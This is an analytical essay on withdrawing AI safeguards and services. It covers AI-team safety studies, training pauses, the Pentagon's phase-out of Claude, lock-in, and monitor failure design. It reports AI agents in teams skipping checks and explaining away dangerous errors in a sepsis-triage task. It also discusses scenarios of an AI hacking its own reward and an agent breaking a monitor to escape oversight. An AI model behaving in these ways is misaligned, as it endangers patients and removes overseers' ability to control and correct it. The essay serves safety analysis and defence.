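In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI agents check less when they share the work. They gave the same task either to one agent or to a team of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

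The teams sacrificed more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models don't always have larger gaps. In a second task, where a news recommender had to trade readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, the smallest of the five.

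Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer dangerous errors. When they did find one, they were less likely to fix it. Some ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. These differences statistically account for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task, but that doesn't prove they caused it, because the researchers observed the behavior rather than assigning it. The link was weaker in the recommender task.

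Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file.

Srinivasan and colleagues did not test removing a safety lead from a team that had been relying on it, but their figures suggest how its loss could leave a user worse off than never having had it. Suppose a hospital would have kept using a single agent, and switches to a team only because a safety lead makes the team safe enough. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 26 percentage points higher for teams with a lead than for teams without one, and about 24 points higher for single agents than for teams without a lead. If the hospital later drops the lead to save money, the share of cases caught falls by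 about 26 points. About 2 of those points are the lost benefit of having switched, and the other 24 are excess harm that the hospital would have avoided by staying with a single agent.

The hospital could recover much faster than one whose doctors had lost their skills. A model starts each task with the same abilities, whether or not a safety lead took part in the last one, unless the developer retrains it between tasks. The risk is greater if the lead is removed during a task, when the other agents may have left some checks to it, and nobody tells them it has gone. This is speculative, and the experiments used only Claude models.

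### What accumulates during a pause

Restraints on development, unlike monitors, limit AI's power directly, and the worry is what happens when they end. A pause on training larger models doesn't automatically stop factories from making chips, companies from building data centres or researchers from finding better methods. Once the pause ends, developers can use all of this at once. People who make this argument call the unused capacity an overhang.

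Suppose the largest possible training run triples in size every year, and the largest run so far has size 1. The table shows what a two-year pause does if hardware keeps improving as usual.

| Year | No pause | Pause, then no limit | Pause, then a limit that triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 3 |
| 4 | 81 | 81 | 9 |

If the limit disappears after two years, developers can go straight from size 1 to size 9, the size they would have reached by then without a pause. The additional danger comes from the speed of the jump, as with solar geoengineering. Without the pause, developers would have spent a year using a model of size 3 and might have discovered problems they could fix before building anything larger.

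Better methods make the jump bigger. If they cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, two years of progress would turn the ninefold jump into an 81-fold one. But researchers need large training runs to test some of their ideas, so a pause would probably slow them down. If methods improved only threefold over the two years, the jump would be 27-fold, and AI would still be well short of where it would have been with no pause.

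After a pause in AI development, AI could overshoot the level it would have reached without the pause if developers saved their training budgets and spent them on one enormous run. A pause might also give weaker companies time to catch up, which could intensify the race when it resumed. And if governments treated the pause as a solution, they might delay other safety laws.

### Making the jump smaller

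Governments could restrict hardware as well as training. If they held the growth in computing capacity to 50 percent a year, the possible jump at the end of a two-year pause would be 2.25-fold instead of ninefold. Chips are easier to count than ideas, but they also run existing AI models, so a strict limit would hurt those models' users. Even without a limit, investors would have less reason to pay for new data centres during a pause. If capacity only doubled each year, the jump would be fourfold.

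Researchers could also use the pause to make AI safer. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down so that risk prevention has time to keep up. But a pause that ends all at once gives researchers less extra time than its length suggests. In the table, a run of size 9 becomes possible in year 2 with or without the pause, so safety researchers have the same two years to prepare for it. With the pause, they also have no model of size 3 to study in the meantime. The pause helps them prepare only if it frees staff and computers for safety work, or if the limit rises gradually afterwards.

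With the gradual limit in the last column, runs reach size 9 in year 4, after everyone has had a year to study size 3. But the hardware would still allow runs nine times larger than the limit, so if a new government suddenly repealed the limit in year 4, the ninefold jump would happen then. Closing the gap over four years would require raising the limit about 5.2-fold a year, which is faster than the original pace but much more gradual than a ninefold jump overnight.

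### OpenAI's short pause and Amodei's proposed wait

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in late September 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company decided to pause on 25 September. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

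OpenAI did some safety work while training was paused. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. Training resumed with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI therefore replaced the pause with other restraints rather than simply withdrawing it.

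If the largest feasible run triples every year, it grows by about 3 percent in eleven days, and by less if the pause began on 25 September. Nobody could distinguish a jump of that size from ordinary progress. The pause also applied only to OpenAI, so it can't show how rival companies would behave if a restraint ended for all of them on the same day.

Amodei's November essay proposes a longer wait, legally required, of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever better successors. The largest feasible run would grow by 20 to 31 percent during one wait. The requirement is still a proposal, so no one has experience of enforcing or repealing it.

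The waits could add up, because each new generation of models would bring another. If four generations each had to wait, and each wait delayed the next training run by its full length, the total delay would be 8 to 12 months, and repealing the law could allow a two- to threefold step. The actual step might well be smaller, because the rule would restrict what a new model may be used for, and developers could keep training larger models without using that model.

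## Why can dependence on AI become too costly to reverse?

Dependence on AI takes longer to undo than a restraint on AI, which a government can repeal overnight. Lock-in is a state in which leaving a system is so difficult or expensive that users stay even when they would prefer to leave. A hospital is locked in if it no longer trusts its AI but keeps it because nobody there can run the wards without it. Keeping an AI because it is the best one available isn't lock-in.

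Lock-in raises termination risk because it discourages people from switching off a system that has become dangerous. Some of its causes, such as the loss of trained staff, also increase the harm if the system disappears for another reason.

### How a firm gets locked in

Suppose the software firm's agents now write most of its code and run its systems. The firm first has to connect the agents to its other software. Each connection is a small program built around one provider's model, with instructions that staff have adjusted until that model follows them reliably.

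A rival then offers an equally good service that would save the firm $400,000 a year, or $2 million over five years. Each of these programs costs $100,000 to rebuild and test. If the firm has 10 of them, moving costs $1 million and is worth it. If it has 30, moving costs $3 million, so the firm stays. Its current provider could raise the price by almost $200,000 a year without losing the firm's business.

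Next, the firm loses the people and procedures it would need to work without AI. It doesn't replace programmers who leave, and nobody updates the instructions for releasing a product by hand.

Competition also raises the cost of giving up AI. If rival firms use AI to fix faults within an hour, customers come to expect it, and a firm that goes back to human programmers loses those customers even if its programmers are as good as ever. Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that firms that want to keep some decisions for people may have to give them up because their competitors don't impose that limit on themselves. If every firm gave up AI at the same time, none would lose customers to a faster rival, so each firm's costs could be much lower than if it acted alone.

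Finally, the agents may produce work that only AI can maintain. If they add a million lines of code a year and nobody reads them, within a few years the firm's products will run on code that no employee has ever understood. Rehiring the old programmers wouldn't solve this quickly, because they would know only the code written before they left.

### One provider, or AI in general?

The connecting programs make the firm depend mostly on one provider. The lack of staff, the faster competitors and the code nobody has read make it depend on AI in general, since any sufficiently capable model could do the work. A firm might therefore be able to change providers in a month but still be unable to work without AI for a week.

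The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 is a good test of the first kind of dependence because the Pentagon was a very large customer that had relied on a single model for some of its most sensitive work.

### Why the Pentagon ordered Claude out

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the military's classified networks. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, which Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) called a small fraction of the company's $14 billion in annual revenue.

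Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. According to 吳's *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (2026), published by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the company considered current models too unreliable for such weapons, while the Pentagon held that the military and the law should decide on lawful uses. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

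On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Some accounts date the designation to early March, when formal notice followed. The military and its contractors had six months to remove Claude.

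### Seven months to leave

Some users left almost at once. Within days, ten defence start-ups backed by one investment firm had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that supplies intelligence analysis and helps choose targets for weapons (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

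Operations already under way were harder to change. The military reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran even after the ban (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026). In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other products (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

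A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models is simple, but staff had to take apart each connection to other software separately, and every replacement needed security approval. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Maven contained instructions and automated workflows built with Claude Code, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Joe Saunders, who runs a company that supplies the government with security software, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

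Some of the delay was deliberate. Developers didn't want to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and a Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change. The head of technology at one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle. Others complied and did some of Claude's former work by hand in Microsoft Excel.

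These people would have preferred to keep Claude, so they weren't locked in. Hegseth wanted to leave, and the connections, approvals and reluctant staff slowed the move but did not stop it.

The Pentagon's deadline passed around the end of August, but the exact date is unclear because *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (TechNews, 2026) describes a 1 September deadline for the Air Force Research Laboratory's contractors as earlier than the Pentagon's. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). In early October, officials confirmed to the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

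Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. On 27 August a judge in California blocked the wider blacklist but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one. The government planned to stop using Claude partly because it feared that it could suddenly stop working. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

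### Was Claude still in Maven?

Officials and the BBC's sources disagree about how long the most important use lasted. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But according to 吳, several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October to analyse intelligence, including for operations against Iran. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC article in Spanish, reports that the Pentagon had used Claude for this analysis through Maven.

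The two accounts may be more consistent than they look. About a tenth of the move remained in September by Michael's figure, so some use in the following weeks is unsurprising. He may have meant that Palantir had finished its part, while the BBC's sources may have been describing other tools or a few teams that hadn't yet switched. Or one side may have been wrong. Michael didn't explain how he measured the 90 percent, and the last tenth may well contain the hardest work.

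### Slow to remove, but replaceable

One reading of the case is that even the Pentagon, with vast resources and a direct order from the president, couldn't remove one company's product in six months. A former defence official told the BBC that such systems are not "plug and play" and that removing them is painful.

The Pentagon did leave Claude in about seven months, well under the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had suggested for certification alone. OpenAI, Google and xAI, the company behind Grok, already had defence contracts. In February a senior official had told Axios that competing models "are just behind", but by September Michael claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster. He also said that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", because any company's model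 can fall behind.

Michael had a reason to say the change had gone well, and the staff who praised Claude had built their work around it. One official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to features the government systems lacked, such as the ability to build agents or connect the AI to email, so the comparison doesn't show how much the loss of Claude itself mattered.

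The harm that staff and contractors described was mostly lost time and the work of rebuilding software. If an operation had failed because of the change, the military might have kept the failure secret, so outsiders can't put an upper limit on the harm.

I think the second reading is stronger for dependence on one provider. Most of the military's losses also look like ordinary losses of a benefit. Analysts had used Claude on classified networks for less than two years, so many presumably remembered how to work without it. Those who returned to Excel were roughly as well off as if they had never had Claude.

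Misplaced trust may be an exception. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that people may keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes after switching to a model that makes different ones. An analyst who had never used AI wouldn't have this problem, though the problem should fade as people get to know the new model.

The phase-out was also far gentler than a sudden withdrawal, because Claude kept running while its replacements were on their way. If Anthropic's models had stopped on 27 February, Stanley's estimate implies that some military operations would have gone without them for at least seven weeks before starting to move to another product, though the Pentagon might have moved faster in an emergency. And because the Pentagon replaced one AI with others, we can learn little from its experience about what would happen if it had to do without AI altogether.

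### When a whole society depends on AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a society could become unable to do without AI. Firms start by using AI for emails and administration, then let it run projects, departments and supply chains. Competitors have to follow, and once AI sets the speed of business, people need more AI to keep up. Eventually, markets and essential services can't stop using AI without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills to take over again.

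In this account, control can pass to AI through steps that each save time or money and look sensible by themselves, without anyone deciding to hand it over or any AI seizing it. Armed forces face even stronger pressure, because a country that removed AI from its military could lose a war to one that hadn't. The Pentagon's dispute with a supplier fits this, since the Pentagon argued about the terms of use but never proposed to go without AI.

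Hendrycks and colleagues explain why people would find it hard to stop depending on AI, but they don't measure how far this dependence has gone or how quickly it is growing. They compare AI to power grids, which people can't shut off without immense harm. The comparison also counts against the word "irreversible", because engineers restore power after blackouts and hospitals run on generators in the meantime. Blackouts do harm, but few people would conclude that their country should never have had electricity.

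Anyone arguing that losing AI would leave a society worse off than if it had never adopted AI also has to explain why the society wouldn't just return to where it would have been without AI.

### If an advanced AI stopped working

One scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* shows how dependence on AI could become too costly to reverse. Growiec and Prettner imagine an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and has taken over the important decisions. It replaces the machines that people designed with robotic factories and specialised computers that nobody can run or repair without it. People also can no longer understand its technology.

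An AI that people have come to depend on could stop working if it altered itself to receive unlimited reward without doing any work, or if it expected a bad future and switched itself off. People would then have to rebuild with their own labour, perhaps from a primitive level and amid violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner say that whether this would threaten humanity's existence depends on the state of the world at the time. Stopping would do no such harm if the AI had not yet replaced anything.

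Their formula for economic output helps to identify what does the damage:

Y = F(αK, A(hN + ψχK))

The first part, αK, is the physical work done by machines. The second is thinking, to which people contribute hN (their average skill times their number) and AI contributes ψχK (the efficiency of its programs times the available computing power). A is the level of technology. F combines physical work with thinking, and a lot of one can't make up for a lack of the other.

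If the AI stops, its contribution to thinking falls to zero, and output becomes F(αK, AhN). Growiec and Prettner don't compare this output with that of a world that never had AI, but their formula allows the comparison. Output should be lower than in that world only if people have lost skills, can't run the machines or can't understand the technology.

The figures below are made up, and assume that each unit of output takes one unit of physical work and one of thinking.

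| Situation | Physical work available | Thinking available | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had AI | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI running | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI stops, people keep their skills and can run the machines | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| AI stops, people have lost half their skills | 10,000 | 50 | 50 |
| AI stops, skills have halved and people can run few machines | 20 | 50 | 20 |

In the third row, output falls by 99 percent, but only to the level it would have been at if people had never had AI. That would still be a catastrophe if the population had grown to depend on the higher output. In the last row, output falls to a fifth of that level because people can no longer run most of the machines.

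### Could it have been worth it anyway?

The good years before a collapse also affect whether a society is better off building AI. Growiec and Prettner calculate how late human extinction would have to come for a society to be no worse off on balance than if it had never built such an AI. They compare an economy that grows by 1.75 percent a year forever without the AI to one that grows by 30 percent a year with it until everyone dies on a known date.

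With the paper's discount rate of 3 percent a year and a middling assumption about how quickly extra wealth loses its value, faster growth would make up for extinction only if extinction came at least 196 years after the AI takes over. On that assumption, people who are already fairly well off gain little from becoming thousands of times richer, so the faster growth raises total welfare by only about 0.28 percent. Extinction at year 196 would cancel that gain, because the years after it also count for about 0.28 percent of the total at a 3 percent discount rate.

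The break-even date depends heavily on these assumptions. If extra wealth keeps more of its value, the date could come after only 20 years. With the middle assumption about wealth and a discount rate of 0.2 percent instead of 3, it comes after more than 3,500 years. A collapse that left survivors would be less bad than extinction, so it could come earlier and still leave society no worse off. But a calculation that gives almost no weight to people living 200 years from now is a poor reason to accept their deaths.

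### The dilemma of the off switch

Dependence makes it harder to shut down an AI that may be dangerous. Suppose there is a probability p that a warning is correct, that ignoring a correct warning would cost H lives, and that a shutdown would cost C lives because of the services it interrupts. If we consider only lives, and the shutdown would work, it is worthwhile when

p > C/H

Suppose leaving a dangerous AI running would kill 10 million people. If shutting it down would kill 1,000, a 1-in-10,000 chance that the AI is dangerous is enough to justify a shutdown. If society depends on AI so heavily that a shutdown would kill a million, the chance has to exceed 1 in 10. People would then ask for more evidence after a warning that once would have made them shut the AI down immediately. By the time the evidence arrives, other people and systems may have acted on the AI's harmful outputs, and switching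 it off won't undo that.

The required probability stays the same if AI becomes more dangerous as quickly as people come to depend on it, because H then grows along with C. But a government would then face enormous losses whichever way it was wrong.

An off switch is also useful as a threat. When a regulator tells a company to fix a dangerous fault or face a shutdown, the company will take this seriously only if it believes the regulator would follow through. Once a shutdown would close hospitals and stop payments, both know the regulator probably wouldn't order one.

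Sienicki and Sienicki suggest judging control by whether people could take a task back from AI in practice, not by whether they have the right to. They also distinguish stopping one component from stopping the whole process. Switching off a single model may achieve little if other copies are running or other software continues to carry out its instructions. Extra copies can keep a useful service running, but can also make a harmful process harder to stop.

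The same conflict affects the main proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that countries can deter one another from using AI to seize dominance by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, including by attacking data centres. If those data centres also run a country's hospitals and food deliveries, an attack would harm many more civilians. The threat would then be less credible, and carrying it out would be more likely to start a war. Using separate data centres for training new models and for providing everyday services would reduce this problem.

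### What would a wide shutdown cost?

Hendrycks and colleagues call the cost of turning AI off increasingly "prohibitive" but don't estimate it. A useful estimate would have to distinguish what AI adds to the economy from what would stop working without it.

Suppose a country produces $30 trillion a year, or about $82 billion a day, and AI adds 5 percent of that. If people could immediately go back to working without AI, a shutdown would cost about $4 billion a day. But if half the economy couldn't operate without AI, because AI schedules deliveries and approves payments, the shutdown would cost about $41 billion a day, ten times what AI's share of output would suggest.

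The harm also depends on how long the shutdown lasts. After an outage of a few hours, firms can catch up on much of the work they missed, as most users of Claude and ChatGPT presumably did after the September 2026 outages. After several weeks, some firms would go bankrupt, and food or medicine might run short. But people would also find other ways to work, so the daily harm could rise at first and then fall.

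A shutdown can also be partial. A government might stop the most powerful models but leave simpler ones running in hospitals, or stop agents from acting on their own but still let people ask them questions. These options make the threat of a shutdown more credible, because the government doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and stopping the economy.

### Several providers, stored models and human skill

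There are several reasons to doubt that a society would stay trapped or fail to recover, but each is convincing only for some kinds of withdrawal.

| Event | Would other providers help? | Would stored models help? | Would trained people help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider withdraws | Yes | Yes, with computers and permission to run them | Yes |
| Computing centres lose power across a region | Only those with computers elsewhere | Only on computers that still have power | Yes |
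| A government shuts down all advanced AI as dangerous | No | Only simpler models without the danger | Yes, but perhaps far too slowly |

Having several providers is the best answer to dependence on one. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's dispute encouraged new providers. The military suddenly began asking one start-up with 19 employees for demonstrations and faster progress. But having more providers doesn't help a society that has to stop using AI altogether, and it may make stopping harder by encouraging people to hand over more work to AI.

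An AI that suddenly stops working is less likely to cause a lasting collapse if people can restart it from a saved copy. Unlike an expert who dies, the model would return with all its abilities. If an advanced AI altered itself and stopped working, people could load last month's version. The collapse would last only if something prevented this recovery. For example, the saved version might soon make the same change to itself, the computers might also have failed, or people might no longer know how to start them. Saved copies don't help when the model itself is dangerous, since the copy would be just as dangerous.

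Human skill is the only protection that works in every row of the table, but it may not be enough. People who remember how to schedule deliveries by hand may not be able to schedule as many as the AI did. In a society that had relied on AI for generations, most workers might never have done their jobs without it.

Even if a society could eventually recover from losing AI, many people would die first if food ran out in weeks and rebuilding took years. The length of the buffer period therefore matters more than whether recovery is possible in principle. Gradual recovery is still the strongest objection to calling dependence permanent. People rebuild after wars and epidemics, and they would still have books, tools and each other. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society that hasn't recovered by some date might still recover later, and that it can recover without restoring every institution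 or technology it had before.

Competition makes it hard for firms to keep enough trained people to work without AI. A firm that does so pays for them every year, while a rival that doesn't can charge less until the AI stops. If the firm fails before then, its trained staff won't be available when they are needed. A national rule requiring all firms to keep some ability to work without AI would remove most of this disadvantage within the country, but foreign competitors could still undercut them.

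## How can a safeguard or an AI service be withdrawn safely?

Withdrawing a safeguard or an AI service is reasonably safe if, while people adjust or find a replacement, harm stays close to what it would have been if they had never had it. Different precautions address different dangers. For example, a slow phase-out helps when the danger is that the withdrawal happens too quickly, but it doesn't help when a backup fails at the same time as the main system.

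### Slowing it down

The software firm could end its monitor contract over six months instead of overnight. It would move one team of agents at a time from the monitor to human reviewers, and count the damaging actions that get through before moving the next team. If far more get through from the first team than would have with the old reviewers, the firm finds out while the monitor still covers the other teams.

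The firm should remove the agents' access to the customer database before it removes the monitor, because the reverse order leaves the most dangerous access unmonitored. It should also tell people what has changed, because programmers who think the monitor still checks every command won't check the commands themselves.

During the overlap, the firm pays for both the monitor and the reviewers. The evidence that phasing is worth this expense comes mostly from other fields. In climate models, ending solar geoengineering gradually avoids the shock. Malaria researchers worry less about bed nets, which wear out slowly, than about drugs that are stopped on a fixed date. The Pentagon had six months to phase out Claude and kept it running in the meantime, and the harm that staff described was mostly lost time.

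Phased withdrawal fails when nobody can keep the old system running, as in an outage or a sudden bankruptcy. It is also the wrong choice when the system itself is dangerous.

### Backups that fail separately

Software that relies on an AI service can switch to another provider when the first stops responding. *ChatGPT Down?* (Ganglani, 2026) recommends this and several smaller measures. One is to retry failed requests after partly random delays, so that thousands of customers don't all retry at once. Another is a "circuit breaker", which stops sending requests to a service that keeps failing.

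A backup helps less when whatever takes down the main service also takes down the backup. Anthropic reports about 13 hours of downtime for Claude in 90 days, and OpenAI reports about 8 hours for ChatGPT. If the two failed independently, a firm using one as the backup for the other would be without both for about 3 minutes in 90 days. If even a tenth of Claude's downtime also took out ChatGPT, the firm would be without both for at least 78 minutes. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures can become correlated in this way when essential institutions share models, infrastructure or decision processes.

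A backup monitor can also work badly once it takes over. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied hazard-analysis methods from industries such as aviation to an imaginary but typical AI developer that uses coding agents in-house. One danger they identify is that a developer upgrades its agents overnight while its monitoring is still tuned to the old ones. Switching to a backup monitor in an emergency creates a similar mismatch if the backup isn't tuned to the current agents. The firm therefore has to test the backup on its current agents and retest it whenever they change.

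The cheapest independent backup may be a short program without any AI, such as one that blocks every deletion. It is much cruder than an AI monitor, but it can run on the firm's own computers and keeps working if a model provider's service stops.

### Keeping people in practice

People can keep a skill by regularly working without the AI. If an AI lets an employee do 30 percent more work, spending one day in twenty without it lowers output by only about 1 percent.

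Ordinary work may give reviewers little practice at catching damaging actions, though. When the software firm's twelve reviewers read everything, the 25 damaging actions a month came to about two each. Someone who returned to reviewing for one day a month would see one about every ten months. The firm would have to plant fake damaging actions in that day's work and count how many the reviewers catch.

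Research on pilots suggests that people should also practise the thinking that automation normally does for them. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised it, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The study had no group of pilots who had never used automation, so it can't show how much skill these 16 had lost. But it suggests that an employee who can still write code by hand may no longer be able to work out why a system is failing.

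Practice without AI also fails if people use it anyway. In the experiments on AI and learning, some participants who were supposed to work alone used a chatbot, and employees with a deadline have more reason to do so.

### Limiting what people put at risk

A firm that trusts its monitor tends to give its agents more access. Before granting each new permission, the firm can guard against this by asking what would happen if the monitor suddenly stopped working.

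In the earlier example, losing the monitor cost the firm $125,000 a month because its agents had gained access to more valuable systems. With the old limit on access, it would have cost $25,000 a month. But keeping the limit would have meant giving up the extra work the agents could do with wider access, and that work may well be most of the reason for buying the monitor. A sensible compromise is to widen access only where the firm can undo mistakes.

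Limits can work, as American floodplain regulation seems to have worked behind levees, but limits on AI agents could easily erode. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions to a rule can pile up while each one looks reasonable, monitoring rules that have caught nothing disappear, and pressure to get work done weakens every control at once.

AI developers have made similar promises about their own models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. EU law obliges leading developers to have such a policy, but this promise is voluntary, and companies can change limits they set themselves.

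### Notice, exit plans and old models

Advance notice helps with lock-in because leaving a provider takes time. Storing records, instructions and test cases in a form that any model can use also helps, because the firm then has less to rebuild. The main drawback is the extra engineering, and the firm may have to avoid features that only one provider offers.

The strictest relevant law is probably the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires them to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming the service its clients receive. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move its data to another supplier or in-house, and test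 the plan sufficiently. Under Article 30, the contract must provide for a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

DORA doesn't cover hospitals or software firms. A contractual transition period does little good if the supplier has no money to run its computers, or if a government has ordered it to stop at once. A bank could meet the requirement with a plan to move from one AI to another, so the law doesn't ensure that the bank's staff could manage without AI.

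AI providers' notice periods are shorter and more limited. In its 2025 developer documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That may be enough for a firm with a few simple uses, but the Pentagon's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month before some operations could even start to move. The promise covers planned retirements, not outages, bans or the suspension of a customer's account. It also doesn't guarantee that the replacement will behave like the old model. Chatbot users can get less warning than developers, as when OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

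In November 2025 Anthropic also committed to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a company that keeps them can run the model again. The commitment prevents retired models from being lost, but it doesn't give customers any right to use them. It would also end if Anthropic went out of business, which is when some customers would need it most.

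### Should the agents stop when the monitor stops?

The designers of a monitoring system must decide what happens when the monitor does not respond. The system can block everything until the monitor is working again, which is called "failing closed", or let everything through, which is called "failing open".

Suppose the software firm's agents do $1,000 of useful work an hour. Without a monitor, their ordinary mistakes cost about $170 an hour. There is also a 1-in-10,000 chance each hour of a disaster, such as the permanent loss of the customer database, which would cost $20 million. The firm could rule out the disaster by blocking irreversible actions, but the agents would then do a fifth less useful work.

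| Response | Lost work per hour | Ordinary mistakes | Expected cost of disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt all agents | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Let them continue | $0 | $170 | $2,000 | $2,170 |
| Block irreversible actions only | $200 | $170 | $0 | $370 |

Blocking irreversible actions is easily the best choice here. But if the chance of disaster were one in a million, letting the agents continue would cost only about $190 an hour on average. The firm probably can't tell which figure is closer, since it has never had such a disaster, and it could be wrong about which actions it can reverse. That uncertainty is a good reason to halt more than the average costs alone would justify, especially as halting is fairly cheap. With 13 hours of downtime in 90 days, stopping the agents completely would cost the firm $13,000 a quarter, or 0.6 percent of the agents' work.

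Failing open also lets an attacker, or an agent trying to avoid being watched, get what it wants by breaking the monitor. Failing closed lets an attacker stop the firm's work instead, which is usually less dangerous. The greater risk with failing closed may be that somebody will eventually lose patience and switch off the shutdown rule if it halts the agents every few days over minor faults.

For each hazard they found, Carlucci and colleagues set one requirement to prevent it, one to correct it if it happens anyway, and one to repair any harm. Three of the hazards are relevant to withdrawal.

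| Hazard | Correcting it | If harm has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards don't match the model's abilities or independence | Detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover | Halt the model, review what it did, and resume only after validating the safeguards |
| The AI acts faster than its overseers can detect and intervene | Slow the AI, or hold its outputs until they can keep up | Halt it, review the unwatched actions, and remove the cause of the delay |
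| Other systems' dependence on the AI prevents a safe shutdown | Restore the ability to shut down before the AI takes further safety-relevant actions | Cut it off another way, such as by isolating its network or cancelling its credentials, then redesign the system |

A monitor's failure can create the first two hazards immediately. The agents keep their abilities but have fewer safeguards, and the remaining human overseers are slower than the monitor was. In both cases, the requirements allow the firm to restrict or slow its agents without stopping them.

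The requirement for a failed shutdown is harder to meet, because if the firm can't shut an agent down, it can't easily keep the agent from acting while somebody repairs the switch. The firm therefore has to build a second way to cut the agent off before the first one fails.

Carlucci and colleagues derived these requirements by reasoning about public documents, without operational data from a real developer, and they don't rank the hazards by likelihood or severity. Their work is useful as a checklist, but it can't show how often such failures happen or how well the requirements would prevent them.

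### One failure in four stages

Suppose the firm's monitor stops at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the firm has prepared for this.

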